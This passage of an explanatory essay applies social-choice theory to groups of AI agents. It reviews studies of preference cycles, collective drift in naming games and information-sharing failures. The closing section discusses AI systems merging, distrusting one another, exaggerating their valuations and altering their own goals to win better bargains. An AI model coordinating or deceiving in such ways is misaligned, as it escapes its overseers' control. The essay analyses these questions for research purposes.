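- Under a *random dictator*, the country adopts the favourite level of one citizen, chosen by lot.

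The one-agent model treats each country as having a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. Jørgensen and colleagues repeatedly weakened citizens' preference for polluting, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would then pollute. They used 1,000 of these cases to train a neural network to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the country's goal, then tested it on 500 new ones. The baseline in the table assumes that the changes in preferences don't affect pollution.

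| | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

We can tell without a simulation that the one-agent model can fit the first rule. Adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of the same form, so the country behaves exactly like one agent with that utility. The remaining 5% of the error comes from the network's imperfect learning. The result for median voting is more informative because the mathematics doesn't guarantee a good fit.

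However, the citizens' preferences already satisfy the main restriction that makes median voting work. If other countries' pollution stays the same, each citizen's utility rises to a single peak and then falls as her country's pollution increases, because *b* and *d* are always positive. In the simulation, *a* lies between 0.35 and 0.65, *b* between 7/*n* and 13/*n*, where *n* is the number of citizens in the country, and *d* between 0.05/*m* and 0.15/*m*, where *m* is the number of countries. For example, a citizen in a country of 200 might have *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.02. If the other countries pollute 5 units in total, her favourite level for her own country is about 2.1.

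Everyone's preferences are therefore single-peaked along the same line. The simulation shows that a country can behave much like one agent when its citizens' preferences have this structure, but it doesn't test countries whose citizens can hold any preferences. A harder test would include citizens who think a middle level is the worst, or have countries vote on two quantities at once.

The random dictator fits the one-agent model poorly because the country draws a new dictator each time. Nobody could predict its choice, even with complete knowledge of its citizens. A permanent dictator would fit the model perfectly, because the country's utility function would be that citizen's. A good fit therefore shows that a group is predictable, but not whether it takes its members' views into account.

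### Copies of one model

Many groups of AI agents consist of copies of one language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Such a group would satisfy a restriction on its members by design if every copy always gave the same consistent answers. Any rule that adopts unanimous answers would then make the group consistent.

But a language model's answers usually involve some chance, so copies can disagree, and a single copy can give different answers to the same question. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes how a model choosing between two options at a time can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It explains these cycles as a mixture of several rankings, each consistent.

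Suppose a model ranks our company's options like Ana half the time (build, buy, pay out) and like Ben the other half (buy, pay out, build). If we ask it about each pair once, and it is equally likely to use either ranking each time, its answers have a one-in-four chance of forming a cycle. Asking an odd number of copies for complete rankings would help, because one of the two rankings would have a majority and the group would adopt it. But if the model ranked the options like Ana, Ben and Carla equally often, a large group of copies would almost certainly produce a cycle.

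So building a group from copies of one model doesn't guarantee that its members satisfy value restriction, although it may make this more likely. Copies trained on the same text might tend to see a question in the same terms, which would give them something like meta-agreement. This is a conjecture, and whether it holds may depend on the question.

Copies could also help a group avoid the conflict between combining its members' beliefs and combining their goals. The more promising way to do this is to give the copies the same goal but different information, so that they share values without having identical beliefs. This works only if their preferences stay the same when they start interacting.

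### Preferences that depend on the size of the group

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how interaction changes what agents choose. In their game, two agents are picked at random from a group, and each chooses one of two words, such as "her" and "his". Each agent gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Agents remember at most their last five encounters. They don't know the group's size and get no reward for agreement across the whole group.

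Each group consisted of copies of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or QwQ-32B. Flint and colleagues measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible set of remembered encounters. They then simulated large groups by drawing the agents' choices from these probabilities, and checked that the results closely matched those they got by running the models directly.

Nearly all the groups settled on one word, but not always the word that an agent with no memories preferred. In groups of 24, tested on eleven pairs of words, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one where single agents were neutral, and sometimes led the group to settle on the word that single agents liked less. All four models started with almost the same attitude to "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o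 and Llama settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", about 60% of groups of three settled on "African". This rose to 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and nearly all groups of 1,000. Size could even change which word the agents chose. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

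A few lucky matches early on can decide the result in a small group, but such accidents tend to cancel out in a large one, so the result there depends on how agents respond to what they remember. Those responses can reverse an initial preference. For example, agents might start out favouring one word but switch to the other more readily whenever they meet it. Flint and colleagues point out that in a simpler model of the game, where agents' preferences don't depend on memory, an existing preference can only get stronger.

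This is not an Arrow-style aggregation problem, because the agents had only two options. The groups became consistent simply by becoming unanimous. But some agreed on the option that all their members had initially liked less, so a group can be coherent without reflecting its members' initial views. A developer can't tell whether a group's preferences are coherent by questioning one copy or by testing a group much smaller than the one they will use.

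The agents' only stake in the words was matching their partners, so preferences about more important matters might be harder to shift. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Groups still developed preferences that single agents lacked, and larger groups had stronger ones, but whether reversals also occur needs further testing. None of the groups mixed different models.

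### Failing to share what they know

A group of copies with the same goal can also reach a wrong answer because its members don't share their information. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested this with a kind of problem that psychologists have long given to human groups.

In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village. West City lies across a bridge and East Town through a tunnel. A mudslide has blocked the road to North Hill, but there are also walking trails. All four agents know this, and each also has one fact of its own:

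- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- The truck has reported a fire that is blocking all traffic.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the villagers should walk up North Hill. But no agent can work this out alone, and nobody tells the agents that they have different information.

Li and colleagues ran three tasks of this kind with GPT-4.1 agents and with 96 people in groups of four. The table shows how often they chose the right destination.

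| | Some of the facts, before discussion | Some of the facts, after discussion | All of the facts, before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 agents | 1.1% | 20.0% | 43.3% |
| People | 19.8% | 15.6% | 41.7% |

Discussion helped the AI agents, but they still did much worse than single agents that had all the facts from the start. When every agent had all the facts, discussion raised accuracy from 43.3% to 68.9%, so the agents could benefit from discussion but had difficulty combining facts scattered among them. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with six models on nine tasks. Discussion improved accuracy in about 41% of the 54 combinations of model and task, while giving agents all the facts produced significantly better results than discussion in 87%.

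A better voting rule could not have solved this problem, because if all four agents favour East Town before they talk, any rule that respects unanimity will choose it. One remedy is to collect every agent's facts and give the full list to all of them, though this is harder when nobody knows which facts will matter.

Li and colleagues also varied the GPT-4.1 agents' instructions on how to argue, from very cooperative to very hostile. The share of agents that gave the right answer rose with hostility, from 17.8% to 33.9%. But the share of four-agent groups in which more than half the agents were right fell to zero, because the agents that found the answer failed to persuade the others. A developer who wants agents to agree may therefore have to accept that fewer of them will question a mistake.

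Developers have since released stronger models than the ones in these two studies, and newer models may be better at pooling information.

### From one model's cycles to a group's

Neither experiment could have produced a Condorcet cycle or a discursive dilemma. The naming game had only two options, and the agents in the evacuation tasks each chose one destination without ranking the others or judging connected propositions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* concerns cycles in the choices of a single model, not in votes among several.

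There is a mathematical reason to expect cycles when agents vote on many options, such as every draft of a document. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), which concerns the human preferences that developers use to train models, proves that if at least three voters rank the options at random, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of options grows. The proof divides the options into small separate sets. Each set has the same chance of containing a cycle, so the chance that none of them does shrinks rapidly as the number of sets grows. With three voters, each set of three options has a 1 in 18 chance of a cycle, as in our board example. 120 options make 40 such sets, so the chance of at least one cycle is about 90% or more.

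Copies of one model don't rank options at random, so they may produce far fewer cycles than this. Discussion could reduce the number further. *Finding shared decisions in stakeholder networks* (2016) simulated agents that influenced one another through a social network before voting, and they were able to avoid cycles and reach a consistent ranking. But those agents followed simple programmed rules, and language models may not influence one another in the same way.

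A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask each agent in a group to rank at least three options, or to judge connected propositions like those our board considered, and then count how often the majority's answers were inconsistent. Comparing groups before and after discussion, and groups of copies with groups of different models, would show whether a shared origin limits the agents' views enough to keep majority answers consistent, as a domain restriction does.

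### Coalitions that do not maximise expected utility

So far we have asked whether a group can behave like a single rational agent. The AI researcher Richard Ngo conjectures that every agent is itself a coalition of smaller agents that partly cooperate and partly compete, and that a coalition need not maximise expected utility. He describes much of this proposal as vague and tentative.

His argument starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which implies that a group of expected-utility maximisers can itself maximise expected utility only by maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose two AI systems share a computer, and each values every hour of computing time equally. If their merged agent gives more weight to the first system, that system gets all the time. If it weights them equally, it is indifferent to how they divide the time, so the slightest outside incentive could lead it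 to give one of them all of it. Tossing a coin would be fairer, but an expected-utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. The loser would also have a reason to break the agreement.

Ngo therefore expects rational agents to agree on a procedure that each has an incentive to follow. When two people share a cake, for example, one can cut it and the other can choose a piece. Agents can't foresee every decision they will face, so they can bargain over procedures more easily than over outcomes. He suggests that a coalition might form its beliefs through an internal prediction market, where members bet on what will happen, choose its plans by auction, and settle its values by vote.

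Ngo favours choosing each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes. This avoids Arrow's theorem because the result is a lottery instead of a ranking, and it encourages members with different favourites to support a compromise. If the coalition drew one ballot for each decision, it would be following the random-dictator rule, which produced the least predictable countries in Jørgensen and colleagues' simulation. Ngo's suggestion is less erratic because the coalition would judge plans by how closely their likely results matched the vote shares. He accepts that a coalition's procedure may sometimes be too incoherent to attribute beliefs or goals to the coalition.

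Critics have objected that two AI systems would not settle for an arrangement if another was better for both. They argue that the arrangements that can't be improved in this way are those that create an expected-utility maximiser, perhaps after a coin toss to decide which one. Equal weights may also be more attractive than Ngo suggests. Suppose an hour of computing time will be worth 2 to one system and 1 to the other, and each is equally likely to value it more. If they split the hour, each can expect 0.75. If they agree to give the whole hour to whichever values it more, each can expect 1.

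Ngo replies that each system would then have a reason to exaggerate how much it valued the time, and that the loser would have a reason to back out. A merged agent could also stop serving one of them once it had power over both. Two systems that don't trust each other may sensibly each keep some power, even if this is less efficient, much as democracies accept the drawbacks of political competition.

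Another objection is that parts and wholes may work differently. The cells of an animal survive or die together, so evolution strongly favors cooperation among them, while separate animals often compete. Developers usually train a language model as a single unit. A theory that treats a mind, a company and a group of AI agents the same way could miss these differences.

How AI systems could act as a group depends on whether they can prove their intentions to one another. Critics suggest that two systems could jointly supervise the construction of a successor and check that its program gives both their goals the agreed weight. Ngo thinks this would work only if the systems' goals were written explicitly in their programs, and today's neural networks don't store goals in such a readable form. A system could also change its own goals before the negotiation to get a better deal. If AI systems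 find ways around these problems, they could merge into the kind of agent that Harsanyi described. Otherwise, they will need procedures that work among members who might lie.
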